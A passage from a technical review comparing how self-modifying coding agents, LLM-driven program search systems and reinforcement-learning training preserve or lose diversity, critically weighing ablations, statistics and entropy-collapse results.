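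In the Polyglot comparison that Fu and colleagues list, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 30.5% and the DGM scored 27.1%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule doesn't measure how agents differ or protect unusual ones, so the 3.4-point gain probably reflects better use of the lineages it has. The gain could also come from the new way of allocating tests. Fu and colleagues see a weakness in that method, since agents that happen to receive easy tasks look better than they are.

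### Sharing experience across branches

In the DGM, an agent learns only from its own lineage. If one branch invents a useful tool, agents in other branches have to reinvent it. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades et al., 2026) lets branches learn from one another. The system picks two parents at a time and pools their records, which include earlier edits, a failed task and its log. Each parent then reads the whole pool and edits itself.

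This system does measure novelty. It describes each agent by the set of test tasks it solves and calculates the distance between two such sets. It then computes novelty as novelty search does, using the four nearest neighbours. The two agents with the highest values of

score × √novelty

become the parents. The square root softens the effect of novelty but leaves it with considerable influence. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks and has a novelty of 0.16 gets 0.16, which puts it ahead of an agent at 60% with a novelty of 0.04, which gets 0.12.

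Because this descriptor is noisy, the measure also rewards unreliable agents. If an agent always solves 20 of 60 tasks and has an even chance on another 20, two copies of it would each solve about 30 tasks but have only about 25 in common. The copies would be about 0.17 apart, which is further than the agent with a novelty of 0.16 is from its neighbours.

Weng and colleagues compared their group system with their own version of the DGM. Each system produced 60 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 40 on Polyglot, and both used the same models, switching to a stronger one partway through. The group system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, while the DGM scored 56.7% and 68.3%. The paper gives one score per method and doesn't report the spread across repeated runs.

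The study's analysis suggests that most of this gain came from making better use of variety. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that drove the improvements on SWE-bench. The best agent in the group system had eight of them, and the best DGM agent had five. The DGM also produced the other four, but in branches that didn't lead to its best agent. The best group agent also drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the best DGM agent.

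In another test, the researchers inserted a bug into an agent's scaffold and counted the iterations until it was repaired. An agent paired with a related agent without the bug needed 1.4 iterations on average, while an agent working alone needed five. This test measures the effect of access to a working example, and two agents with the same strategy might do just as well.

No ablation isolates the novelty term. The group system changed both how parents are chosen and what information they receive, so testing whether the novelty term contributes anything would require a run with sharing but without that term. Sharing might even narrow the population over time, since agents that read the same records may adopt the same tools. On SWE-bench, the fifth-best group agent scored 58.3%, above the DGM's best. This shows that good ideas spread widely, but not whether the agents still worked in different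 ways.

### Comparing lineages

The Mendel Gödel Machine provides a cleaner test of how a system uses variety, because it keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing parents and mainly changes the evidence behind each edit. Liu and colleagues use three kinds of edit:

- Clonal mutation, the usual kind, starts from one failed task.
- Reaction-norm mutation compares the same agent's records on two tasks and looks for a shared weakness.
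- Cross-lineage hybridization compares two agents from different lineages on the same task. If one solved it, the failing agent looks for what the other did differently and adapts that idea to its own code, without copying the code itself.

Only the third kind requires more than one lineage. The system more often assigns tasks that an earlier agent has failed, so that different lineages attempt the same tasks and can be compared. These comparisons use existing records, so they require no further tests.

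The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine started from the same agent, and each had 200 tests and 24 edits. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent scored 68.3%, the Huxley agent 73.3% and the Mendel agent 78.3%. The gap between the last two is three tasks. On a similar Polyglot subset, the starting agent solved 50.8% of tasks, the Huxley agent 77.9% and the Mendel agent 93.2%.

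The Polyglot advantage also transferred to two other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers projects in several programming languages, the starting agent scored 41.7%, the Huxley agent 43.3% and the Mendel agent 55.0%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, they scored 16.7%, 13.3% and 26.7%, respectively.

Liu and colleagues then removed each new kind of edit in turn. The Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 74.6% without hybridization and to 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation. At first sight, hybridization seems more important, which would be good evidence for keeping separate lineages.

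But both reduced versions scored within about two tasks of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither kind of edit and scored 77.9%. Taken at face value, each kind of edit adds almost nothing by itself, while the two together add 15 points. The two kinds might reinforce each other, but an unusually lucky run of the full system would produce the same pattern. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the high cost limited the number of repeated runs. Running all four versions a few more times would show which explanation is right. The paper's bit-string model can't do this because it has no traps.

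### Better estimates of which agent is good

SIFT, the tree search that Fu and colleagues propose, attacks a different problem. Testing an agent on a benchmark is slow and noisy, so SIFT first asks a language model to compare each new agent's code with that of up to ten strong earlier agents. It combines the judge's verdicts into a single ranking. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is then proportional to

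exp(−α × judge rank − β × score rank) / (1 + times chosen)^η

where α, β and η set the importance of each part. With η equal to 1, the last part closely resembles the DGM's factor for the number of children. It likewise encourages the search to spread out without checking whether agents differ.

On the full Polyglot benchmark with o3-mini, SIFT reached 35.1% with a strong judge and 29.8% without one. Three further runs with o3-mini scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The DGM reached 30.7% after 80 iterations, while SIFT ran for at most 30, but a different model made the DGM's edits. Removing SIFT's judge left the rule for spreading out unchanged, so the five points gained with the judge seem to come from better estimates of quality. Fu and colleagues report no run without the exploration term, though one would be affordable, since a search with o3-mini cost only about $90 to $150.

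An experiment on Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks, shows that a short test can badly mislead a search. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used during the search. The top-scoring agent from a run with the judge and the top-scoring agent from a run without it each solved 19. When Fu and colleagues tested both three times on all 89 tasks, neither did better than the starting agent, which averaged 29.2%. The main addition to one of them was a self-checking routine that was off by default.

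The agent the judge preferred had solved 18 of the 50 tasks, but it averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark. A greedy search would instead have built on one of the agents that solved 19. This supports the suspicion that greedy controls lose partly because they select agents based on noise in the scores. If so, more careful testing could deliver some of the benefit that researchers credit to diversity.

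The judge may also help the search find stepping stones. In one run on Polyglot, it gave its highest rating to an agent that several others outscored, and that agent's child reached 42% on the search tasks, the best score of the run. This is a single example, chosen after the run. Across 50 agents from another Polyglot run, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with their measured scores. This shows that the judge can recognise good agents, but doesn't establish whether it can predict which agents will have good descendants.

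### Agents that edit the rule for choosing parents

In all of these systems, people wrote the rule that keeps the search spread out. An agent that could change this rule might narrow its own search. An appendix to *Hyperagents* tests this. Zhang and colleagues started with a rule that picks parents at random from the archive and let the newest agent rewrite it. They compared this with a rule that stayed random and with their usual handwritten rule, which favours agents with high scores and few children.

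Each version had five runs on paper review and robot reward design together. The starting average was 0.030. The random rule reached a median of 0.428 (0.407–0.432), the editable rule 0.491 (0.387–0.512) and the handwritten rule 0.532 (0.384–0.586). None of the differences was statistically significant.

Random choice ignores scores, but it still reached about four fifths of the handwritten rule's result. Without an archive, the average of the medians for the two tasks was only about 0.06. Keeping earlier agents available therefore mattered far more than the rule for choosing among them. With random choice, a bad edit affects only one branch, while a search that always continues from the newest agent passes the damage on to every later agent.

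The agents did keep exploring. In every run, they replaced random choice within a few iterations with a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard rule for balancing exploration against exploitation. It adds a bonus to each agent's score:

score + c × √(ln(total children + 1) / (own children + 1))

The bonus is largest for agents with few children, and c sets the weight given to exploration. Some later versions added a diversity bonus, and several runs increased c by 40% when scores stopped varying. This formula probably appeared many times in the editing model's training data, so the result may show only that the model can reproduce a textbook answer. The archives from these runs also show the search concentrating increasingly on promising agents, as expected under such a rule.

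Another system suggests that agents don't always choose more exploration. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), one fixed model played text-based games, rewrote its scaffold between rounds, and also rewrote the strategy that decides which version to build on and which to keep. Allowing it to rewrite the strategy raised the score from 46.0% to 65.0% on TextWorld and from 36.4% to 44.6% on Crafter, a survival game. It made little difference on three sets of puzzles with held-out tests. The model could change every part of its search strategy at once, including how it looked for edits, so these gains can't be attributed to better choices of which version to build on.

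The two searches that Zhou describes in detail changed how they explored in different ways. On one of the puzzle sets, the model gradually increased the number of versions it kept per round from one to three. On Crafter, it wrote itself a rule against exploring too aggressively near a plateau. This rule is nearly the opposite of what the hyperagents did when their progress stalled, and it could trap a search at a local optimum. The Crafter search ended after five rounds, one round after its best version, which is too soon to tell whether the rule did any harm.

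## Ablations of program search with language models

AlphaEvolve and similar systems use a language model to improve a program, such as one that packs circles into a square or schedules jobs on a server, but the search system itself stays the same. Program search is still a useful comparison for self-modifying agents, because in both, a language model proposes every edit and a search procedure decides which candidates to edit next. Testing a program often takes a minute or less, so one run can cover hundreds or thousands of candidates instead of a few dozen.

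AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines islands with MAP-Elites and can rewrite entire codebases. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) lists the tuning of GPU kernels (low-level routines that run on graphics chips) and data-centre computing among AlphaEvolve's large-scale uses. These uses suggest that the system works as a whole, but they don't show which parts are responsible. Google hasn't released the code, so the evidence on individual parts comes from open-source systems with similar designs, mainly OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve.

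### How a system combines islands and MAP-Elites

CodeEvolve, the system that Assumpção and colleagues built, typically runs five or ten islands. Each has its own population and its own MAP-Elites archive. One round on an island goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a parent. At the start of a run, the system favours high scorers 80% of the time, and the top-ranked program is then ten times as likely to be picked as the tenth. The other 20% of the time, it picks any program at random and has a model rewrite the instructions too.
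2. Show a language model the parent along with two or three other programs, called inspirations, and ask it to edit the parent.
3. Test the child and add it to the population. It also enters the archive if it is the best program so far in its cell.
4. Every so often, copy some of the best programs to the two neighbouring islands. The island's top program never migrates, and no program leaves its home island more than once.

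If the best score stops rising, the share of random choices gradually increases, up to 50%.

Islands keep lineages apart, while the archive can supply inspirations and parents that differ from the current leaders. How well the archive does this depends on its descriptors. CodeEvolve's default descriptors are a program's score and running time, neither of which describes how the program works. In the maze experiments, a descriptor based on the score did much worse than one based on where the robot ended up.

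### Removing MAP-Elites or migration

Assumpção and colleagues tested CodeEvolve's archive and its migration between islands on one problem, packing 32 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve's reported total is 2.93794. CodeEvolve beat it with either of two kinds of MAP-Elites archive, but not when it kept only the highest-scoring programs. In the migration tests, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's total only when the islands were connected in a ring. Connecting every island to every other did only slightly better on average than no migration, probably because good programs spread everywhere and the islands became alike.

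These results fit the theory well, but beating AlphaEvolve is an unreliable test. CodeEvolve's best total was 2.93957, less than 0.1% better than AlphaEvolve's, and in one set of three runs the full system fell short of AlphaEvolve once. A version that beat AlphaEvolve half the time would still fail in all three runs one time in eight. For these two ablations, Assumpção and colleagues also used only one problem and one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B.

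CodeEvolve also reports an ablation that removes several of the system's components at once, on a wider set of problems. The full system found the best single solution on every problem, although a reduced version had a higher average on two of them. This comparison can't separate the effect of diversity from that of the other components, such as showing the model a program's ancestors.

### Strong and weak descriptors

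*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) gives more direct evidence on descriptors. LEVI is a program-search system with a MAP-Elites archive. Its descriptors come from the structure of the code, such as the number of loops and operators, and sometimes from scores on individual test cases. To start with a varied set of programs, LEVI has a language model write them one after another, with instructions to make each different from the last, and keeps even those that score badly.

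Tanveer removed each feature on two tasks, transaction scheduling and spot scheduling. Transaction scheduling means ordering database operations so that they conflict less. In spot scheduling, a program decides when to run a job on cheap cloud machines that may disappear at any moment and when to pay for reliable ones. The table shows average final scores over three runs.

| Version | Transaction scheduling | Spot scheduling |
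|---|---|---|
| Full LEVI | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| Weaker descriptors | 68.0 | 45.2 |
| No varied starting programs | 62.8 | 42.3 |

Stronger descriptors helped only on spot scheduling. Tanveer's explanation is that this task has several workable kinds of solution, whereas nearly all good programs for transaction scheduling belong to one family.

Tanveer sorted the archived spot-scheduling programs into five families using embeddings. With weaker descriptors, 42% of the elites were in one family and 35% in another. With the full set, 50% were in the largest family and 30% in the next, so the full set didn't spread the elites more evenly. Measured by entropy, the archive held the equivalent of 3.3 equally common families with the weaker descriptors and 3.1 with the full set.

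The bigger difference is in which families survived. With the weaker descriptors, over a third of the archive consisted of a cautious kind of scheduler that averaged 44.5 and never scored above 49.3. The family that made up half of the full system's archive averaged only 38.4, but its best member reached 50.4. We would expect this if a family with a higher average crowded out one with a higher maximum. Still, the best score with the weaker descriptors was 49.3, only about a point lower, so stronger descriptors may have made good results more reliable rather than much better.

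The version without the special starting programs had the most varied archive, measured by the average distance between elites, but it scored worst on both tasks. Much of LEVI's advantage seems to come from the start of the run. On spot scheduling, LEVI nearly reached its final score within about 50 tests, which suggests that one of the starting programs, or a close descendant, was already almost as good as anything the search found later.

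LEVI also outscored OpenEvolve on transaction scheduling, 67.6 to 59.9, with the same model and 750 tests each. Removing the step that asks for different programs at the outset lowered LEVI's score by 5.5 points, so that step could account for roughly two thirds of its lead. A self-modifying agent could easily do something similar by starting from several differently designed scaffolds.

### Mixing model families

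Another way to get variety is to use several models to write the edits. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tries this on Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated memory. DEI extends Digital Red Queen, and its MAP-Elites descriptors are memory coverage and a combination of code length and survival time.

One version used a single search. Another ran four parallel searches with copies of the same model, and a third ran four with different models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The parallel searches exchanged their best programs after each round. A single search made 250 model calls per round and each of the four parallel searches made 62, so the total budget was almost the same.

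At the end, the single search had filled 63.0% of the cells, four copies of one model had filled 59.0%, and four different models had filled 80.6%. The QD scores were 20.5, 29.9 and 45.9, respectively. The gain in coverage therefore came from mixing models, not from splitting the search. Gurkan and colleagues found that a model repeatedly asked for edits can keep returning to a few forms, so it makes sense that models that return to different forms would fill different cells.

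The effect on quality is less clear. On average, the mixed group's programs beat or tied more human-written opponents than those from the other two versions, whichever of the four models is compared. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, the averages were 85.0% for the mixed group and 82.5% for four copies, with standard deviations of about nine and eleven points. Donaghy and Rastogi don't report the number of runs. Their plot's caption also contradicts their table by giving the highest QD score to the copies of one model.

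Tanveer's results suggest that mixing models helps only on some problems. LEVI normally uses a small model, but occasionally shows a larger one several dissimilar programs and asks for one that belongs to none of their families. On a load-balancing task, this raised the average score from 57.2 to 63.9 for the same money, though some of the gain may reflect the larger model's greater ability. The small model alone had ended up with structurally identical elites. On transaction scheduling, the small model alone scored slightly higher, 67.4 to 64.7.

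### Thirty search procedures against a greedy baseline

The largest study of program search gives a much less favourable picture. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, compared 30 search procedures using more than 3.1 million model-written candidates. They combined four models with three problems, which makes 12 model-problem pairs. The models ranged from 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. The problems were:

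- packing 26 circles into a square
- the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible
- an inequality from analysis, where the program has to construct a function that scores well on a certain ratio

Gupta and colleagues' greedy baseline always edits the best program found so far. At each step it prompts the model for several versions of that program, tests them all and switches to a new one only if it scores higher. They ran this baseline 100 times on each pair with a small Qwen model and 30 times on each of the other pairs. They ran every other procedure five times per pair, with the same number of candidates per run as the baseline.

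To rank the procedures across all 12 pairs, they used a majority-win statistic:

1. For each pair, take the procedure's best score from its five runs.
2. Draw five of the baseline's runs at random and take their best score.
3. Count the procedure as the winner if it beats the baseline on at least seven of the 12 pairs.
4. Repeat the random draw 100,000 times. The statistic is the share of draws in which the procedure wins.

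A procedure exactly as good as the baseline would average about 0.39 rather than 0.5, because a six-all draw doesn't count as a win.

The top procedure, which edits the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier program the other 20%, scored 0.914. OpenEvolve with all its components enabled came last, at 0.033. The next table shows the reported results, as percentages averaged over the four models, for the greedy baseline, the top procedure and three others.

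| Procedure | Circle packing | Heilbronn | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy baseline | 87.2 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| 80% best, 20% random | 88.1 | 57.9 | 93.9 |
| Always random | 81.7 | 42.5 | 93.0 |
| OpenEvolve, one island | 76.1 | 50.0 | 91.7 |
| OpenEvolve, several islands | 81.6 | 42.6 | 91.6 |

A little exploration helped on the Heilbronn problem with all four models and made hardly any difference on the other problems. Choosing every parent at random did worse than the greedy baseline on 11 of the 12 model-problem pairs.

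The winner's lead could easily be luck. A procedure no better than the baseline would score 0.914 or more about 2.3% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 30 such procedures would do so is roughly even. After Gupta and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the p-value rose from 0.023 to 0.678. No procedure was significantly better than greedy search across the whole set.

OpenEvolve's poor result is better established. On 10 of the 12 pairs, its one-island version had a lower average score than at least 95% of the averages from five greedy runs drawn at random. Gupta and colleagues also built OpenEvolve up in stages, which on nine pairs included a version with the same parent selection but no inspirations. Adding inspirations from a MAP-Elites grid lowered the average on eight of the nine. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model on the Heilbronn problem, where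 the average rose from 23% to 59%.

In these runs, though, MAP-Elites only supplied extra programs for the model to read and did not choose the parents. The experiment therefore tests the effect of showing a model varied examples rather than that of breeding from a varied archive. Keeping a larger set of top programs as possible parents made little consistent difference either. That is less surprising, since the ten best programs may all be near-copies of one another.

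### Simple baselines and noisy tests

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) used even simpler controls. Independent sampling prompts a model many times to write a complete program from scratch and keeps the best one. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, and prompts it for another batch. Neither method uses the scores until the end.

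Sequential sampling and independent sampling were each compared with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, spending $20 per method on each problem. Sequential sampling won four, tied two and lost three. Independent sampling won two, tied two and lost five. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so its comparison with sequential sampling is best treated as a draw. On ten programming-contest problems with 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

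Problem formulation mattered more than the choice of method. On one of the nine problems, where lower is better, every method reached 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to allow a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also had a large effect. ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in three of three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

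These results are evidence against complicated search procedures, but not against diversity. The simple methods put no selection pressure on the population, so they can't converge by favouring high scorers. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may have done worse on the contest problems because it works through programs one after another and can pursue a poor approach early, which would be premature convergence.

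Their experiment with scaffolds is closer to self-modification. It compared three methods of designing scaffolds for a small model that answers questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition: independent sampling, ShinkaEvolve, and ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents. Each method chose the scaffold that scored highest on the 2024 questions, and the researchers then tested it on the 2025 questions. All three scaffolds did worse than a majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. The scaffolds' scores fell by more than 10 points between the two years, while the majority vote's score fell by about five.

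The 2025 questions were probably harder, but noise explains much of the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's score to half a point takes more than 60 attempts per question. The searches used three, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, the highest score among them would be about five points too high. Testing more scaffolds increases this error, as does adding cells to an archive if each cell keeps its luckiest candidate.

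Retesting only the most promising scaffolds is a remedy that takes little extra compute. When this was combined with comparing whole score distributions rather than averages, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a ten-way majority vote.

### Why the studies disagree

Chance accounts for some of the disagreement. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the greedy baseline with the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 32% on the Heilbronn problem over 100 runs, but its best run reached 88%. With so much variation, almost any procedure could come out ahead when each version is run only three times, as was usual in the CodeEvolve and LEVI studies.

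The studies also tested components in different ways. Assumpção and colleagues removed MAP-Elites from a system whose other parts they had designed to work with it, while Gupta and colleagues added parts to a greedy search. A component can be necessary in one design and harmful in another. The systems also used different descriptors. Tanveer describes OpenEvolve's as a few features of the code, and LEVI scored five points lower on spot scheduling with weaker descriptors.

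Smaller models may perform worse when given inspirations. With the 3-billion-parameter model, OpenEvolve averaged less than 1% on the Heilbronn problem, compared with 11% for the greedy baseline. With the 120-billion-parameter model, it was within a point of the baseline on the other two problems. The CodeEvolve and LEVI ablations mostly used models with about 30 billion parameters. But OpenEvolve didn't beat the greedy average on any problem with the largest model either, so model size can't be the whole explanation.

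Short runs leave little time for islands to improve the results. The largest model wrote only 160 programs per run, or 40 per island with four islands. CodeEvolve tested between about 750 and 2,800 programs per run on three problems where Assumpção and colleagues counted them. Self-modifying agents have even smaller budgets than the shortest of these searches, so using several islands is hard to justify for them.

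The results also depend on the problem. On a smooth problem, steady improvement works well and effort spent on weaker candidates is mostly wasted, as the proofs about OneMax suggest. Transaction scheduling seems to be this kind of problem. The inequality, however, had a clear trap for the 20-billion-parameter model, whose 30 greedy runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. Programs in the low group mostly improved their function in very small, cautious steps. All nine final programs that took large steps ended in the high group, while 11 of the 16 most cautious ones remained in the low group. OpenEvolve didn't raise the average for this model on the inequality, but restarting would help, because chance determined which group a greedy run ended in.

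Greedy search may also have been better suited to these mathematical problems than it is to agents. The problems have nearly exact scores, so the top-scoring program is the best one so far. Noisy scores may partly explain why the greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine performed worse than the full system.

### Starting several procedures and pruning the weak ones

Because no procedure was reliably best, Gupta and colleagues tried a portfolio, which starts several search procedures and stops the weaker ones early. The most successful version starts 12 runs, each with a procedure drawn at random from those in the study. It keeps the best five after a quarter of a run, the best two at the halfway point and the best one after three quarters. This adds up to 20 quarter-runs, or five full runs.

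| Way of spending five full runs | Average score |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen procedure, five times | 82.49% |
| Greedy baseline, five times | 84.35% |
| Five randomly chosen procedures, once each | 84.54% |
| Portfolio of 12, pruned to one | 85.75% |

Using a mixture of procedures gained two points over committing to one at random, mainly because it reduced the harm from a bad choice. It gained only 0.2 points over greedy search. The other 1.2 points of the portfolio's advantage over greedy search came with pruning. Gupta and colleagues did not include a baseline that starts 12 greedy runs and prunes them in the same way, so pruned greedy search might do as well as the portfolio.

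Nearly nine tenths of the gain came from the Heilbronn problem, and more than three fifths of the total gain came from the smallest model on that problem. The researchers simulated the scores by sampling repeatedly from runs they had already done. They picked the best pruning schedule afterwards, although every schedule they tested beat the greedy baseline on average.

A portfolio protects diversity between runs. Each run may still converge on one strategy, but separate runs can converge on different ones, much as the independent lineages do in the proof for deterministic crowding. Using different search procedures adds some variety, because a greedy run and a more exploratory run go wrong in different ways. Unlike MAP-Elites, however, a portfolio doesn't produce a repertoire of different solutions, because it doesn't measure whether the programs differ and keeps only one run.

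A portfolio can prune its runs too early. A run's score at the halfway point predicted its final score fairly well on most pairs, partly because a run's best score can never fall. The score after a tenth of the run was a much weaker predictor. With the 4-billion-parameter model on the Heilbronn problem, the best of five greedy runs scored 56.1% on average. A portfolio that cut 17 runs to one after the first quarter reached only 45.5%, while one that cut more gradually, from eight runs to six, then five, then one, reached 54.2%.

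This limits what a self-modifying agent could gain from a portfolio. If we divided the 80 iterations of one Darwin Gödel Machine run according to the 12-run schedule, each starting run would get four iterations before the first cut. Because that system's scores are noisy, which runs survived would depend heavily on luck.

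## Reinforcement learning and self-training: can entropy bonuses keep a model varied?

Scaffold rewriting and program search do not change the language model, so a search that has narrowed badly can restart with the same model. In weight training, each round continues from the model the last round produced, so going back to an earlier model is possible only if someone has saved its weights.

### How rewarded answers crowd out the rest

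Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check the answers. The most common algorithm in these studies is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats the following steps:

1. The model answers the same problem several times, often eight.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
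3. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated model answers the next batch of problems.

Suppose a model uses strategy A 90% of the time and strategy B 10% of the time, and A currently succeeds more often. Training shifts probability from B to A. When B's probability is 10%, it is missing from 43% of groups of eight samples, and at 1% it is missing from 92%. B therefore gets fewer chances to improve, even if it would eventually have overtaken A.

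Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out when an update lowers entropy. For one standard type of update, the result is

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(ln p, A)

where η is the step size, p is the probability of an option and A is its advantage. The covariance is positive when likely options tend to have high advantages. If a model gives one answer 80% and another 20%, and the likelier one is correct, the covariance is about 0.55 and entropy falls. If the less likely answer is correct, the covariance is about −0.55 and entropy rises, at least until the two answers are equally likely.

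In the experiments, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy problems than on hard ones. Entropy therefore seems to fall largely because a model's most probable answers are usually right. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds that the loss of entropy compounds, because each update uses answers sampled from a model that is already less varied.

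### The trade between entropy and score

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and took no steps to protect entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. A simple curve fitted the relation between the two:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is the score on test problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and its training data.

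For example, if a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, the predicted score is 0.15 at an entropy of 0.6 and 0.33 at an entropy of 0.2. It reaches its maximum, 0.40, when entropy falls to zero. The drop in entropy from 0.6 to 0.2 therefore raises the score by 18 points, and losing the rest can add only about seven more.

When fitted to the first 36 steps of training, the curve predicted scores over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve, which suggests that its constants depend on the model and the data.

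But a curve fitted to runs in which entropy always fell can't show what would happen if something kept it from falling. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, since other researchers saw different patterns with other models and data.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested an adaptive entropy bonus on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The bonus applies only when entropy drops below a target, and its strength is adjusted throughout training. With the target set to the model's entropy before training, entropy fell at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. The score on a set of competition problems kept rising and passed that of the model trained without the bonus, so the improvement did not depend on a lasting loss of entropy.

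Experiments with random rewards also show a gap in the theory. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers in effect by coin flip. The advantages were then unrelated to the answers' probabilities, so the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy. Entropy changed anyway because of clipping, which the formula leaves out. Clipping is the limit that most algorithms place on how far one update can change a token's probability. Scores sometimes improved too, but Chen and colleagues conclude that lower entropy did not cause the gains.

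Falling entropy isn't always a bad sign. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for low entropy without checking any answers. This can work if the model's most probable answers are mostly right to begin with, but the method can't detect when one of them is wrong.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, offer the most useful explanation of why entropy and score move together. They split the entropy of a model's answers into three parts:

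H = h(ρ) + ρ × H⁺ + (1 − ρ) × H⁻

Here ρ is the share of answers that are correct, H⁺ is the entropy among correct answers, H⁻ is the entropy among wrong answers, and h(ρ) is a small term for the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. In the experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, because there are more ways to be wrong than right.

Suppose entropy is 20 among correct answers (H⁺) and 60 among incorrect ones (H⁻). If accuracy rises from 30% to 60% and nothing else changes, total entropy falls by about a quarter, from about 49 to 37, even though the correct answers are as varied as before. Part of the fall that Cui and colleagues measured may be harmless in this way. Total entropy alone can't show how much, so a study of narrowing should measure variety among correct answers separately.

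### Two collapses and one overcorrection

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five training runs for a small model that answers questions by searching for documents over several turns. In the first run, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. The agent's attempts at each question became more alike, and so did their rewards. Learning stalled as a result, although the run didn't crash and looked healthy from outside.

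The next two attempts added an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient. Entropy still collapsed when the coefficient was low, and when it was high the agent learned that uncertainty increased its reward and produced incoherent text. Verma concludes that a fixed bonus has no stable setting, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. This is too strong as a general rule, since Cui and colleagues stabilised entropy with a coefficient of 0.005. But the range that worked was narrow, as coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect and 0.01 made entropy explode.

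A different kind of collapse can begin before reinforcement learning. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter coding model to imitate worked solutions to 5,000 problems, using between one and almost six passes through the data. They then gave each version the same 400 steps of reinforcement learning.

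More passes raised the model's starting pass@1 (the share of problems it solved in a single try) from 15.1% to 18.7%. But they lowered the best pass@10 (the share solved at least once in ten tries) it reached during reinforcement learning from 80.6% to 48.1%. Both measures are averages over three runs.

In one run, the most heavily trained version's pass@10 dropped from 0.527 at step 50 to 0.176 at step 200, then rose to 0.331 by step 400. Before reinforcement learning, every version could solve about 90% to 93% of the problems given 64 tries.

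The algorithm itself helps explain why such a model gets stuck. If all eight answers in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. For a success rate of p, the chance of this is

(1 − p)⁸ + p⁸

At a success rate of 18.7%, about 19% of groups are wasted. The overtrained model's success rate had fallen to 2% by step 200, and at that rate 85% of groups are wasted. Larger groups help only a little, because doubling the group size roughly halves the success rate below which most groups are wasted.

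This calculation explains the slow recovery better than the decline, since a model that receives no updates should not change. Aphale and Liu suggest that momentum from earlier updates and weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero) caused the rest of the decline, but they didn't test this. The gap was also smaller in their more thorough evaluation, which used 128 answers per problem. After reinforcement learning, pass@10 averaged 59.7% for the most lightly trained version and 55.3% for the most heavily trained one. A 6.7-billion-parameter model that started with much higher success rates didn't collapse.

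### Overconfidence

When a model loses entropy, its probabilities also become a worse guide to which of its answers are correct. Jin and colleagues found that before training, their model generally gave correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, as a well-calibrated model should. After training, the probabilities of both kinds of answer had risen and the gap between them had narrowed.

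The researchers then varied the entropy bonus. A negative bonus, which pushes entropy down, made the overconfidence worse, while positive bonuses of 0.001 and 0.002 progressively reduced it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed entropy deliberately. Some of the effect is automatic, since an entropy bonus directly lowers the probabilities that this test measures, so the narrower gap between right and wrong answers is more informative.

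Poor calibration matters most for agents that train without a checker. If an agent picks its training examples by its own confidence, and that confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, it will increasingly train on its own mistakes.

### Comparing the remedies

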